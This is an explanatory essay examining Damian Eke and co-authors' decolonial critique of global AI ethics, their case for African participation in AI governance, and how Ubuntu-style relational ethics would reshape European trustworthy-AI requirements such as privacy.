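# Damian Eke's decolonial critique of AI ethics and his case for African voices in AI governance

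## Who Damian Eke is and the ideas his argument uses

Damian Okaibedi Eke is a philosopher of technology at the University of Nottingham in England. He writes on the ethics and governance of artificial intelligence (AI) in Africa, mostly with co-authors, several of whom he has worked with repeatedly. He and his co-authors argue that global AI ethics rests on the values and institutions of the Global North (the richer, industrialised countries), and that this both wrongs and harms African societies. They want Africans to help shape AI and its rules, and African communal ideals such as Ubuntu to inform its ethics. Since 2025 they have also argued that no AI system in Africa should be called trustworthy unless it is free of colonial patterns. Much of their vocabulary comes from decolonial theory, a body of work on how colonial rule persists after it formally ends.

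### Career

Eke has a background in philosophy and a doctorate in computer ethics from De Montfort University in Leicester, according to the UNGA76 Science Summit's *Co-convenor* profile. He stayed at De Montfort as a research fellow and coordinated data governance for the Human Brain Project, a large EU-funded neuroscience programme. Data governance covers the rules on who may collect, hold, share and reuse data. Eke, Bernard and colleagues (2022) proposed principles for handling neuroscience data across borders, so that researchers could share it openly while meeting data protection requirements.

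He is now a Transitional Assistant Professor in Nottingham's School of Computer Science. RAi UK's *Dr. Damian Eke* page also names him as the university's representative on a board of Responsible AI UK, a publicly funded research programme. Brain data remains a large part of his work. He leads a Wellcome-funded project named BRIDGE and directs the African Brain Data Science Academy, according to the University of Nottingham's *Damian Eke* page. His research for Responsible AI UK concerns decoloniality as a principle of trustworthy AI. In April 2026 he was one of two reporters for the Stellenbosch site at the International Neuroethics Society's *Open Neurodata & Data Governance World Café*, a session on governing neural data. His sole-authored *Ethics and Governance of Neurotechnology in Africa* draws lessons for brain technology from the African experience of AI. His years with brain data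 may also explain why his writing on AI returns so often to who owns a dataset and where it is stored.

### The main texts

Eke's argument begins with "AI narratives", the term Eke and Ogoh (2022) use for all the ways a society portrays and discusses intelligent machines, from ancient myth to press coverage. Their paper, *Forgotten African AI Narratives and the future of AI in Africa*, is a short commentary that grew out of a 2021 workshop. They argue that these narratives have practical effects because designers and legislators absorb them, and they point out that the French national AI strategy and a British House of Lords report both acknowledge the influence of science fiction. African myths, religious ideas and hopes for technology are missing from this stock of narratives. In their view, Africans who take their picture of AI from elsewhere will also take on other people's fears and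 expectations.

A year later, Eke, Wakunuma and Akintoye (2023) widened the subject from stories to ethical principles in *Responsible AI in Africa*, a collection whose topics include chatbots in Nigerian banks and North African AI policies. Kutoma Wakunuma works on information systems and Simisola Akintoye on law. In their introduction, the three editors argue that words such as "privacy", "fairness" and "solidarity" take their meaning from the culture in which people use them. Apparent worldwide consensus on principles, such as that found by a well-known survey of 84 guidelines, may therefore conceal disagreement about what the principles require. A later chapter, by Eke, Wakunuma and the Zambian-born computing scientist Schmidt Shilukobo Chintu, describes AI products already in use in Africa and sets out a roadmap towards responsible AI there.

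In the third text, *Trustworthy AI*, Eke, Wakunuma and colleagues (2025) move from principles to asking what tests an AI system must pass before Africans have reason to trust it. Eke, Wakunuma, Akintoye and George Ogoh edited the twelve-chapter volume, and Eke is the first author of its introduction. The proposal most often linked with Eke's name is joint work from the closing chapter, on decoloniality, which lists Wakunuma first, then Ogoh, Akintoye and Eke.

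### Responsible AI and trustworthy AI

The titles of the two books distinguish "responsible AI" from "trustworthy AI". The 2025 introduction uses "responsible AI" to assign responsibility to people and institutions, never to the machine. It covers the ethical principles they should hold and the duties they owe to users, society and the environment when they design, deploy or govern AI. "Trustworthy AI" refers to the practical and technical conditions that a system must meet in a particular society. Eke and colleagues want both, with trustworthy AI building on responsible AI.

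The line is less firm than this makes it sound. In places they write about systems that deserve trust and in places about systems that people do in fact trust, and the two can come apart. Patients may rely on an app that mishandles their records, or refuse one that works well. The division of labour is also their own. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose 2019 guidelines are their main point of comparison, placed ethics inside trustworthiness: a trustworthy system has to be lawful, ethical and robust. The group then named seven requirements:

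1. human agency and oversight
2. technical robustness and safety
3. privacy and data governance
4. transparency
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. environmental and societal well-being
7. accountability

Eke and his co-editors accept all seven. They doubt that the European reading of them suits other places, since it puts the individual's autonomy and privacy first. They also find the list too short for Africa, where they would add affordability, fit with local conditions and, above all, decoloniality. They have a practical reason to be concerned with a European document, because EU rules tend to become the standard elsewhere (the "Brussels effect"). The EU's data protection regulation spread this way with little adjustment, and they fear that African governments will copy the EU AI Act of 2024 in the same way.

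The quarrel is fairly friendly. Two members of the European expert group contributed to the 2023 book. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh wrote the foreword, and the computer scientist Virginia Dignum wrote a chapter that recommends Ubuntu as a corrective to individualistic views of AI.

### Colonialism, coloniality and the work of repair

The 2025 chapter relies on four related terms. Colonialism is the historical practice of seizing territory, exploiting the land and people's labour, and directly controlling a society's structures. Decolonisation is the movement to undo colonialism, which in politics mainly meant transferring government from colonial administrators to independent states. Coloniality refers to the patterns of power, knowledge and labour that persist after that transfer. Decoloniality is the work of finding and dismantling those patterns.

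Eke and colleagues use the image of a house occupied by a stranger to explain the difference between decolonisation and decoloniality. Decolonisation makes the stranger leave. Decoloniality is everything the owners must do afterwards: clean, repair the damage, renovate to suit their own needs and taste, and ensure that the stranger can return only as a visitor who cannot do such damage again. Independence therefore does not complete the work, and because the work includes renovation, the aim is not simply to restore the house to how it was before the stranger came. Eke and colleagues expressly deny in the chapter that decoloniality is an anti-European critique. They favour a "pluriversal" approach, in which several traditions of knowledge and value exist side by side and none counts as universal.

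The image assumes a single household that agrees on the furniture, which fits Africa less well. The continent has more than fifty states and, by the estimate in Coeckelbergh's foreword, between 1,500 and 2,000 languages. Anyone applying the idea to a product has to ask who decides what "our" taste is.

Others in the field use these terms more loosely. Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, use "decolonisation" for both a territorial task, ending colonial rule, and a structural one, undoing colonial mechanisms in economics, language and thought. Eke and his co-authors call the structural task decoloniality. *Decolonising AI*, by Eke and Reyes Cruz, describes a Responsible AI UK workshop in May 2024 where the philosopher Patrice Haynes also used "decolonisation" broadly, for the recovery of identity, agency and sovereignty and not only the removal of colonial rule.

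Epistemic injustice, a term from another branch of philosophy, means wronging people in their capacity as knowers, for instance by discounting what they know because of who they are. Citing the philosopher Morten Fibieger Byskov, Eke and Ogoh list prejudices about race, gender, social background and accent among its possible causes. They apply the term cautiously, calling the neglect of African narratives "some sort of epistemic injustice". In the introduction to *Responsible AI in Africa* (2023), Eke and colleagues drop this caution and write that a global discussion of responsible AI without African perspectives "amounts to epistemic injustice". In both texts, Eke and his co-authors put off the question of which prejudices, if any, produced the neglect.

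### What comes from earlier writers

The word "coloniality" goes back to the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, who wrote of the "coloniality of power". As Mohamed and colleagues summarise him, this power controls a society along four dimensions: authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge and subjectivity. Most of the 2025 chapter's examples, such as the mining of cobalt for AI hardware, low-paid data labelling in Kenya and ethical standards written in the North, fall under the economy or knowledge.

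Eke's argument also borrows two ideas that adapt Quijano's to digital technology. One is "data colonialism", a term that Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who were not the first to use it, apply to the way companies turn human life into data and so into a commodity. Their definition does not require a former colony, since users in Leicester supply data just as users in Lagos do. Eke and colleagues add that the data comes from African users, often without proper consent, while firms based in the Global North control it and take the profit. Their case for calling this colonial depends on that claim about who gains and who loses.

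They take the term "algorithmic colonialism" from Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, and quote her description of it as a desire to "dominate, monitor, and influence" public life by controlling communication and infrastructure. They connect it with the concentration of AI research in a few countries and corporations, and with intellectual property rules that make it hard for poorer countries to adapt what those corporations build. Their own view is that "whoever controls the data and the algorithm for AI controls the power".

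The largest debt is to Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac. Two of the three worked at the AI company DeepMind when they wrote *Decolonial AI*, and they addressed it to their own profession. They treat AI both as an object, the artefact itself, and as a subject, the network of institutions around it, and they introduce the term "algorithmic coloniality" for the effects of algorithms on the allocation of resources, on social and political behaviour and on existing discrimination. They then recommend three tactics:

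- a critical technical practice, in which developers question the assumptions behind their work while they do it
- reverse tutelage and reverse pedagogies, in which the centres of power learn from the people at the margins
- the renewal of affective and political communities, meaning ties of solidarity between those who build AI and those who live with its effects

Mohamed and his co-authors also separate three views of what decolonising knowledge involves. The decentring view rejects imitation of the West. The additive-inclusive view keeps existing knowledge and makes room for other ways of producing it. Under the engagement view, decolonising starts with marginalised people's needs and the question of whose interests science serves. Eke's position is nearest to the additive-inclusive view, because he and his colleagues keep the European requirements and propose to extend them, although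 their wish to prioritise African needs and languages partly reflects the decentring view. Mohamed and his co-authors also caution that pairs such as "North and South" can oversimplify people's lives, a warning relevant to Eke's texts, which rely heavily on that pair.

In the 2025 chapter, Eke and colleagues acknowledge that decoloniality has a long history but present its application to AI as new. This overstates the chapter's novelty, since *Decolonial AI* had applied decoloniality to AI five years earlier, and the chapter cites it several times. Eke and his co-authors add the idea that decoloniality should be a requirement. The three tactics of 2020 are advice that a research community can follow to any degree, whereas a requirement applies to a particular system, which an assessor can find does not meet it. The chapter proposes questions and methods for this assessment. Eke and Reyes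 Cruz report that participants in the 2024 workshop had already called for decoloniality requirements and for mechanisms to check that developers meet them.

### The kind of AI in view

The earlier texts by Eke and his co-authors are about narrow AI, meaning systems that perform specific tasks. In the 2023 roadmap chapter, Eke, Chintu and Wakunuma discuss only applications that learn from data "for the performance of identified tasks". They treat general AI, which could reason and plan across tasks it wasn't designed for, as only a possibility. Eke and Ogoh also regard narrow AI as the only kind that existed in 2022, but they want African narratives to inform ideas about general AI and superintelligence too.

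The products in the roadmap chapter fit that description. Eke and colleagues mention RxAll, a Nigerian service that checks whether medicines are genuine; BareApp, a Ghanaian tool for diagnosing diseases of black skin; and Curacel, which processes health insurance claims. Each does one task for a fairly definite set of users, so it makes sense to ask whether its designers understood the setting and whether the data represents the people concerned.

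General-purpose models have spread since then, and they make both questions harder. The same model may draft a contract in Nairobi and a school essay in Nottingham, though its developers had neither place particularly in mind. Eke's more recent work has moved toward these models. *Responsible Generative AI for SMEs in UK and Africa*, by Ochang, Eke and colleagues, reports on a workshop about how small and medium-sized firms use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images.

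## The charge that global AI ethics leaves Africa out, and the call for African participation

Before Eke and his co-authors proposed any test for AI systems, they complained about who takes part in setting the rules, briefly in the 2022 paper on AI narratives and more fully in the introduction to the 2023 book. The argument has five steps:

1. Ethical terms such as "fairness" and "privacy" take their meaning from the culture in which people use them.
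2. People outside Africa wrote the guidelines that shape the global debate.
3. African moral traditions have something to add to those guidelines.
4. Leaving the traditions out therefore wrongs Africans as knowers, which makes it an epistemic injustice.
5. It also produces AI systems that fit African societies badly.

### Which steps have an argument behind them

Eke and colleagues support their claim about meaning by appealing to "a general belief" that context shapes what people expect of AI, and to a 2019 review by Alexa Hagerty and Igor Rubinov, from which they infer that words like "bias" and "trust" mean different things to different people. Their one example is a study of Nordic AI policies by S. C. Robinson, who found that cultural values had shaped the national strategies. A doubter would want a case in which an African and a European reading of "privacy" lead to opposite judgments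 of the same product, but the introduction doesn't give one.

The third step is mostly an assumption. The editors write that Africa has well-established philosophical traditions. They concede that its societies are not monolithic, but assert that Africans share values that different communities describe in different words. They leave later chapters to show what Ubuntu, for example, would change in a guideline.

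As Eke and Ogoh use the term, epistemic injustice requires prejudice, so absence from a debate is not enough to establish it. A country may be absent because it has few AI researchers, which may well be unjust, but in a different way. Neither text names the prejudice, so the argument lacks a premise. Mark Coeckelbergh comes close to supplying it in his foreword to the 2023 book, where he thinks Western stereotypes are the likely reason for the "forgetting" of Africa and recalls the starving children on his family's television in the 1980s. His explanation is plausible, but his memory is not evidence about the people who wrote AI guidelines. A weaker version of the charge, which does not require prejudice, is easier to defend. It holds that anyone who writes principles for the whole world has a duty to consult the whole world, and that failing to do so breaches that duty whatever the motive.

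The best evidence that some AI systems fit Africans badly comes from face analysis. In the book's roadmap chapter, Eke, Chintu and Wakunuma cite Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's finding that commercial face-analysis software makes more errors on some groups than on others, and the most on darker-skinned women. They contrast this software with a recognition system from BACE Group, a Ghanaian start-up that used more varied training data so that the system would identify black faces accurately. BACE needed better data to do this, but not African moral philosophy. Bernd Carsten Stahl makes a similar point about medicine in his foreword to the 2025 book. He sees an "easy" problem in the question of whether a diagnostic model built on European patients works for African ones, because scientists can test it and in principle fix it by collecting the missing data, even if the money for that is hard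 to find. To connect the fifth step with the first three, Eke and his co-authors would need an example of a system that failed because its designers held the wrong values, even though their data was good.

### The 84 guidelines

Figures from Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) support the second step. They collected 84 documents from governments, companies and other bodies, coded every passage that stated an ethical principle, and grouped the results under 11 principles. None of the 11 appears in all 84 documents. Transparency appears in the most (73), followed by justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence and responsibility (60 each) and privacy (47). Solidarity, the principle closest to the communal ideals Eke favours, appears in six, mostly in connection with jobs.

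Eke and colleagues write that none of these guidelines "was developed in or for African contexts". The claim that none was developed in Africa holds up, since no African body issued any of them. Issuers in the United States produced 20 of the documents, those in the United Kingdom 14, and EU institutions and the other member states 19, which together is nearly two-thirds. It is less certain that none was developed for Africa, because several documents came from international bodies whose remit includes the continent. These include a UNESCO commission's report on robotics and the principles of UNI Global Union, a federation of trade unions. Jobin and colleagues make the more careful claim that African countries are not represented independently of international organisations. They also drew a mild form of Eke's conclusion, warning that richer countries' hold on the debate "raises concerns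 about neglecting local knowledge, cultural pluralism and global fairness".

Their search was also limited because they used English keywords, included only documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, and stopped on 23 April 2019. Their table contains nothing from China, although the Chinese government had published a national AI plan in 2017, so a country missing from the 84 documents may still have taken part in the debate. The language rule explains less of Africa's absence, since many African governments publish in English or French. But *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, a 2022 review, includes an African text from about that time, a set of AI ethics recommendations that a South African research institute issued in 2019.

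African ethics was not wholly missing from the 84 guidelines either. One of them, the 2017 version of *Ethically Aligned Design* from the engineers' association IEEE, includes a chapter on ethical traditions, the IEEE Global Initiative's *Classical Ethics in A/IS*. In it, a committee objects to a Western "monopoly on ethics" and gives two pages to Ubuntu, drawing on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz and on Desmond Tutu. The committee asks how an AI system affects the community around it and recommends that designers work closely with that community. It also admits that there was "very little research, if any at all" on Ubuntu and such systems, and a disclaimer attributes the views to committee members, not to IEEE. A reader of the guidelines in 2019 could therefore have found an African tradition in them, but only as a subject for further study.

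The survey is good evidence about who wrote the guidelines, but it gives weaker support to the claim about culture and meaning. Eke and colleagues quote its finding of "significant semantic and conceptual divergences" behind the shared principles, but some of the divergence that Jobin and colleagues describe follows the type of organisation. On transparency, for instance, data protection offices and non-profits mainly proposed audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Jobin and colleagues also found disagreement over whether developers, institutions or whole industries should be responsible for what AI does, and they did not attribute it to national traditions. Because the sample included no African issuers, the survey cannot show how an African reading of the principles would differ.

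### An hour at the Mozilla Festival

In their 2022 paper, Eke and Ogoh look for the causes of the exclusion. They based the paper on a 60-minute online session with 16 participants at the Mozilla Festival in March 2021. They split the participants at random into two rooms of equal size and asked them why African narratives about AI are forgotten, what follows from this, how to understand the narratives, and how to make AI more meaningful and responsible for Africa. They collected the answers on a shared digital whiteboard.

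The participants named several causes. African media give AI little coverage. Few prominent Africans take part in the global debate, which the group attributed to weak science and mathematics education, made worse by corruption and gender inequality. There is no shared repository of African AI research, and African scholars struggle to get published. Most of these causes lie within Africa or come from its lack of money. They are hard to reconcile with a charge of discrimination, unless someone can show that journals and conferences also discount the African work they receive.

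Four recommendations came out of the session:

- identify and promote narratives about AI that draw on African people's own history, beliefs, hopes and fears
- anchor AI ethics in African principles
- invest in science education
- bring more varied voices into the global debate

Eke and Ogoh single out the third as urgent because people need the skills before they can build or govern the technology. This priority is sensible, and African governments could pursue it without anyone's permission.

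An hour-long session with 16 people can produce hypotheses, but it can't rank the causes or show how widely Africans hold these views. The random split gave participants a fair chance to speak but didn't make them representative, and Eke and Ogoh give no breakdown of who they were or where they lived. The session's title also included the words "Forgotten Narratives in AI", so those who joined had probably accepted the premise already. The most awkward question for the paper came from the participants, who asked whether Africa has early stories about what machines could be or do, comparable to the Greek myths and science fiction that feed Western ideas of AI. Eke and Ogoh record the question as unanswered. Until somebody collects such stories, it is hard to say whether the global debate has forgotten them or whether hopes and fears about machines took other forms in Africa.

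### European rules as the default

The complaint about participation has practical consequences because of the Brussels effect, the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the spread of European rules beyond Europe. This happens in two ways. A company that sells in Europe may find it cheaper to build one product to the European standard and sell it everywhere, or a government elsewhere may write the European rule into its own law, as Kenya largely did with data protection in 2019. If African governments do the same with the EU AI Act, as Eke and colleagues fear, a legislature in which no African has a vote will have decided African law on AI.

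The EU AI Act sorts AI uses by risk. It bans a few, such as certain kinds of social scoring, imposes heavy duties on high-risk ones, such as screening job applicants, and mainly requires transparency for some others. European legislators defined high risk with European conditions in mind. The Act does not test for affordability or fit with local conditions, two of the requirements that Eke and his co-editors would add for Africa. It also relies on assessors who can check a product and regulators with technical staff, so a country that copies the text without building these institutions will have duties that nobody enforces.

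Copying the EU AI Act still has some advantages. Drafting a law from scratch takes expertise that a small ministry may not have. A firm in Lagos that sells to European customers has to comply with the Act anyway, and a second, different set of rules at home would add to its costs. Governments can also keep the Act's risk categories but change what goes into them. The warning from Eke and his colleagues applies most strongly when a government adopts the Act without asking its citizens which uses of AI they fear.

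### What Eke and his co-authors ask for

Eke and Ogoh want the African Union and national bodies to make including African voices a high priority, and they suggest a public database of African AI research. In the 2023 introduction, Eke and colleagues ask that African moral traditions be taken into account in the global debate. Coeckelbergh, in his foreword, asks outsiders to help "as equal partners".

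The call for fair partnerships comes from a worry about dependence. The editors cite a study by Arthur Gwagwa and colleagues, who found that Africa scores low on readiness for AI and will continue to need help from foreign partners and technology firms. They fear that those firms' values will come with the help. The roadmap chapter compares this with COVID-19 vaccines, where the companies that held the patents controlled supply while poorer countries waited. On that comparison, a partnership would be fair only if Africans owned some of the data and algorithms, and training courses and donated software would not be enough.

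Under the roadmap, Africans should first decide what they want AI to do for them and who should own it. They should then identify the values that designers should build in, and involve people from different countries, languages, professions and social backgrounds in the work. Eke, Chintu and Wakunuma want communities to settle their values and needs before anyone agrees an international framework. They see Africa's communal principles as one contribution to the global debate. The other is variety in data, skills and staff, which would help reduce bias in systems used anywhere.

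The chapter names no standards body or international forum that Africans should join. It mentions the OECD and UNESCO only as organisations that have used the idea of an AI "ecosystem". The omission matters because the ways to take part differ so much. Governments negotiate treaties, while technical standards are written by committees whose members can spare the time. IEEE describes its working group on ethics in system design as free and open to join, but members must still give months of unpaid time to meetings. These committees do decide questions of value. The IEEE Global Initiative quotes the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong, who calls standardisation "an inherently value-laden project" that can make local values look illegitimate when they conflict with liberal democratic ones. A more useful roadmap would identify which committees to join first and who should pay for participation. The notes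 on contributors in the same book would have been a start, since Virginia Dignum's entry alone mentions IEEE, the World Economic Forum, UNICEF and the Global Partnership on AI.

### African participation since 2020

Some of what Eke and his co-authors call for was under way before their book appeared. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, chaired the expert group that drafted UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2020, which member states adopted in November 2021. The Recommendation is not binding, but is probably the most widely endorsed text of its kind. One of its four core values is "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies", which is at least close to the communal ideals that Eke wants represented. Ruttkamp-Bloem also contributed a chapter to *Responsible AI in Africa*, yet its editors describe African ethical principles as "glaringly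 missing" from the global discussion.

But she partly agrees with them. In her chapter she writes that Africa has been "more or less excluded" from AI ethics debates and that Western terms and approaches dominate. Her criticism deserves weight because she had just led a global drafting process, and a chair can steer a discussion without changing the terms other participants bring to it. She proposes rethinking how the principles are formulated, with African communal ethics in mind, while keeping the protection they offer.

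Other opportunities for African participation followed. In July 2024 the African Union's Executive Council endorsed a Continental AI Strategy. This was roughly the leadership that Eke and Ogoh had asked for two years earlier, though member states still have to carry out the strategy. Research ICT Africa, the institute behind the 2019 recommendations, held a public consultation and used it to prepare a submission to the UN's Global Digital Compact, covering data governance, biometric identification and labour. It aimed to offer alternatives to policies that had failed to reduce digital inequality in Africa. The 39 members of the UN's advisory body on AI, which reported in 2024, included Ruttkamp-Bloem, Abeba Birhane and Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, who wrote a chapter in Eke's 2025 book. In 2026 the UN held its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all member states.

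These events refute the charge that global AI ethics leaves Africa out entirely, but the advisory body's own final report supports a narrower version. The body found that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Africans are represented in forums that include every state, but much less in the smaller groups where rich countries often settle their positions first.

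Visa refusals can also keep invited researchers away. Canada refused visas to many African researchers who were due to attend NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, in 2018 and 2019. Organisers can help by moving the meeting, as the organisers of ICLR, another large conference, did when they held it in Kigali in 2023. But host governments decide who gets a visa, and none of the demands in Eke's texts is addressed to them.

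The legal scholar Jake Effoduh argued in 2026 that African AI frameworks themselves imitate foreign models. If he is right, Africans may take part in AI governance and still repeat rules that others wrote, and the African Union's strategy is weaker evidence of an African voice than it appears. But imitation alone does not prove that such a voice is missing, because a government may borrow a rule after weighing it against alternatives. It would help to know whether the drafters considered any alternatives and whether anyone outside the ministry saw the draft.

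It is also unclear whom a seat represents. In the roadmap chapter, Eke and colleagues report that Kenya's government uses facial recognition from the Chinese company Huawei for policing, and they cite reports that Uganda's government bought similar technology to spy on its opponents. Both governments send delegates to the UN. A Ugandan dissident could reasonably object to her government's delegation being treated as the African voice on surveillance, and the roadmap does not explain how her own objections would be heard.

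## African relational ethics and what it would change

Eke and his co-authors want the global debate to take into account African moral traditions, mainly forms of relational ethics, which starts from people's ties to one another and to their community. Their fullest account is in the 2025 introduction by Eke, Wakunuma, Akintoye and Ogoh. They begin with an idea of the person, derive a view of trust from it, and then reorder the European requirements for AI.

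### Ubuntu, ujamaa and umunna

"Ubuntu" is the Nguni word for humanness. Metz (2014) writes in *Just the beginning for ubuntu* that southern Africans often use it to sum up the approach to morality typical of sub-Saharan Africa. Its maxim is that a person is a person through other persons or, in Eke and Ogoh's version, "I am because we are". Ujamaa, which they translate as "brotherhood", is a Swahili word, and umunna is Igbo. Eke and colleagues treat all three as names for the belief that a person's identity and well-being depend on the welfare of the community.

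Ubuntu, ujamaa and umunna are different kinds of things. Ubuntu is a quality that people can have to different degrees. Ujamaa was also the name of President Julius Nyerere's socialist programme in Tanzania, under which the government moved millions of rural people into planned villages in the 1970s, many of them by force. An umunna is a group of relatives who trace their descent through men from a common ancestor. A technology company that took all three seriously might conclude that it had quite different obligations to its users, such as treating them considerately, sharing ownership with them and consulting their elders.

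The idea of the person that they share combines the hardly controversial fact that nobody grows up or gets by alone with the moral claim that people become fully human by treating others well. Metz has turned this idea into a principle, quoted by Oyowe, a philosopher who writes on ubuntu and human rights, that an action is right insofar as it "produces harmony and reduces discord". Metz names two parts of ubuntu, sharing a way of life and caring about the quality of other people's lives, so he means more by harmony than the absence of quarrels.

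### From the person to trust

Eke and colleagues' introduction includes a table of nine African words for trust with English glosses. The Yoruba *igbẹkẹle* means dependence, and the Swahili *imani* means faith or belief. The Zulu *ithemba* covers hope and expectation as well as trust, and the Igbo *ntụkwasị obi* literally means placing one's heart in someone or something. The editors take these meanings as a sign that trust is central to communal life in Africa.

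The inference is weak, because English speakers also use "trust" for faith in God, reliance on a bridge and confidence in a friend, and the table has no European words for comparison. Translations also differ between sources. Eke and colleagues translate the Setswana *tshepa* as confidence in someone, whereas Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange (2025), in *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI*, define it as an expectation that others will behave responsibly. In the Goethe-Institut's *Trust and Trade Interview with Kingsley Omeihe*, Omeihe explains *ntụkwasị obi* partly as faith in a person's reliability or abilities, which British buyers also want to have in their suppliers.

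A better argument comes from the philosopher Cornelius Ewuoso, who holds that people need trust to form relationships and also form relationships for the sake of trust. As Amugongo and colleagues summarise his account, trust is mutual. One side relies on the other's goodwill, the other shows that it is willing to do what is expected, and both become vulnerable. Western philosophers also mention goodwill, but usually want evidence of competence as well. Ewuoso thinks a person can trust someone without being certain of their abilities, as long as she believes they will try to act in her interest.

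Trust based on goodwill is hard to apply to software, which has none. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) argue in *Beyond Abstract Compliance* that trust in AI is trust in relationships that pass through the AI, so the goodwill has to come from developers, clinics and regulators. This fits Eke's view that responsibility belongs to people and never to the machine. Competence is still necessary, since a patient needs a correct diagnosis whatever anyone intended. Eke and colleagues include reliability among their conditions for trust, along with respect, reciprocity, openness, accountability and justice, and they acknowledge that these resemble the European requirements.

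The introduction's more distinctive proposal is to ask whether an AI system maintains the community's harmony, with a focus on collective benefit. Suppose a program checks a clinic's stock records and shows that the manager has been selling the medicines. Accusations follow and families take sides. The program fails the test if harmony means that nobody quarrels. In Metz's sense of harmony, though, the theft had already damaged the community's harmony, and the program may help to repair it. The introduction leaves both readings open, so two honest assessors could reach opposite verdicts.

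Eke and colleagues also count spirits as part of the community. They suggest that people who trust in ancestral guidance may see AI as disrupting the natural order or challenging their beliefs about the soul, though they offer no evidence of how common this is. They propose to dispel misconceptions and to align AI systems with ancestral values such as interconnectedness. Their talk of misconceptions fits poorly with their complaint that outsiders discount what Africans know. Someone may understand AI well and still think it should not take over their ancestors' role. Both proposals would also make people more willing to accept AI without making it more trustworthy.

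### What would change in the European requirements

Among the seven European requirements, which the editors keep, the clearest change concerns privacy. In Africa, they write, solidarity, shared responsibility and collective privacy would take precedence over individual privacy. Human agency could change too, since it depends on what people understand by autonomy. The requirements they would add are:

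- usability under African conditions
- accessibility and affordability
- adaptability to local contexts
- decoloniality, the subject of the book's closing chapter

The first three draw little on Ubuntu. A farmer with a slow connection and little money needs an app that is cheap and works offline, whatever her view of personhood. The European guidelines already mention accessibility under fairness, although they focus more on age and disability than on price. Relational ethics makes the most difference in the reordering of privacy, which the introduction covers in only a few sentences.

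Those sentences don't define "collective privacy." The term most naturally means a group's control over information about itself, and removing names from a dataset does not protect that control. If anonymous records show a high rate of HIV in one village, employers and insurers can turn away anyone who lives there, including people who gave no data.

Suppose a company wants the village's clinic records to train a model that predicts HIV risk. The answer depends on whose consent comes first:

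| | Individual first | Community first | Both must consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 adults consent, the village assembly objects | The company may use the 600 records | It may not | It may not |
| The assembly consents, one woman refuses | It may use the other records but not hers | It may use hers too | It may use the other records but not hers |

Under an ethics that puts the individual first, the company would still have to treat stigma as a risk and try to reduce it, but the assembly would have no veto. Something close to the first case happened in 2010, when geneticists published the genomes of four San men from Namibia. The men had consented, but San organisations objected that nobody had consulted them, and in 2017 San leaders in South Africa issued their own code of research ethics.

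Taken literally, "take precedence" supports the middle column, where the woman loses control of her record. Eke and colleagues probably don't want that, since they also accept the European requirement on privacy. Amugongo and colleagues (2026) are closer to the last column. They call for collective consent and community vetting that go beyond individual consent. In their example of a system that advises doctors on antibiotics, patients also keep detailed control over how their data is reused and can refuse without penalty. Some research protocols in southern Africa already require community consent before individual consent.

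Requiring both means that 600 people who wanted a better diagnostic tool don't get one. The requirement also leaves open who belongs to the community and who may speak for it. Amugongo and colleagues define a community by social ties, which may come from a place, a religion, an ethnic identity or shared practices, so one villager may belong to several communities that disagree. None of these texts settles whether a majority is enough, whether people who have moved to the city have a vote, or what happens if the national government wants the data and the village does not.

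### How far Europe and Africa differ

The 2025 book describes Europe inconsistently. In the introduction, Eke and three colleagues say that the European approach emphasises individuals more than the collective. In the closing chapter, they say that the EU's requirements "prioritise collective well-being" and attribute the strong emphasis on individual rights to the United States. Both statements can be true if Europe lies somewhere between the United States and Africa. But then Europe and Africa differ only in degree, and the introduction itself lists solidarity among the values behind the European guidelines.

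The contrast has firmer support in law. The 1981 African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights lists individuals' duties to family and society and has no article on privacy, while the European Convention on Human Rights explicitly protects private life. However, many African constitutions and data protection laws protect individual privacy. Relational ideas also appear outside Africa. Amugongo and colleagues (2026) compare Ubuntu with Confucian benevolence, the Russian idea of *sobornost* (togetherness) and feminist ethics of care, although they think African communitarianism is unusual in joining solidarity so closely to individual dignity.

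Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange examined how Africans themselves speak about trust by surveying 157 people who had grown up in 25 African countries and worked with AI or studied it. They recruited most respondents through two workshops on trust and AI, held in Namibia and Ghana in 2023. The questionnaire had 36 questions, mostly on five-point scales, and ended with a question about what trust meant to the respondent. About 90 per cent of respondents had university degrees, and 46 people worked outside Africa.

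Respondents overwhelmingly agreed that nobody succeeds alone and that people must always consider their families, neighbours and colleagues. They split over a second statement, that everyone has the right to do whatever they want without considering how their community might judge them. Of those who grew up in Namibia, 55 per cent agreed, as did 53 per cent of South Africans. Most respondents from Zambia (83 per cent), Ethiopia (60 per cent) and Nigeria (52 per cent) disagreed. South Africa is the country most closely associated with Ubuntu, so majority support there for the individualist statement complicates a simple contrast between African relational ethics and individualism. However, some countries had few respondents, and many people evidently saw no conflict between the two statements.

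The descriptions of trust were just as mixed. Respondents used "reliable" and "reliability" most often, 34 times in total, followed by forms of "believe", 28 times. "Harmony" is not on the published list of recurring words, but many respondents used moral language about goodwill, honesty and loyalty, and one called trust "reciprocity, a two-way relation". Amugongo and colleagues conclude that people combine communal and individual ideas in different ways. The survey can't show how Africans differ from Europeans, because it included no Europeans. Its respondents were also highly educated and answered in English, so their views may differ from those of villagers who have never attended an AI workshop.

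Trust also varied with where people lived. Of the 111 respondents living in Africa, 76 trusted AI that a local doctor or national hospital used, compared with 16 of the 46 who worked abroad. Respondents were warier of AI in finance, government, hiring and policing than in weather planning or translation. Brookings' *Rebuilding trust in governance in Africa* describes a similar distrust of government, citing a summary of 30 Afrobarometer surveys in which fewer than half of respondents said they could trust their president, and fewer still trusted the police, courts or parliament. The article attributes this distrust to failed institutions, not to African society.

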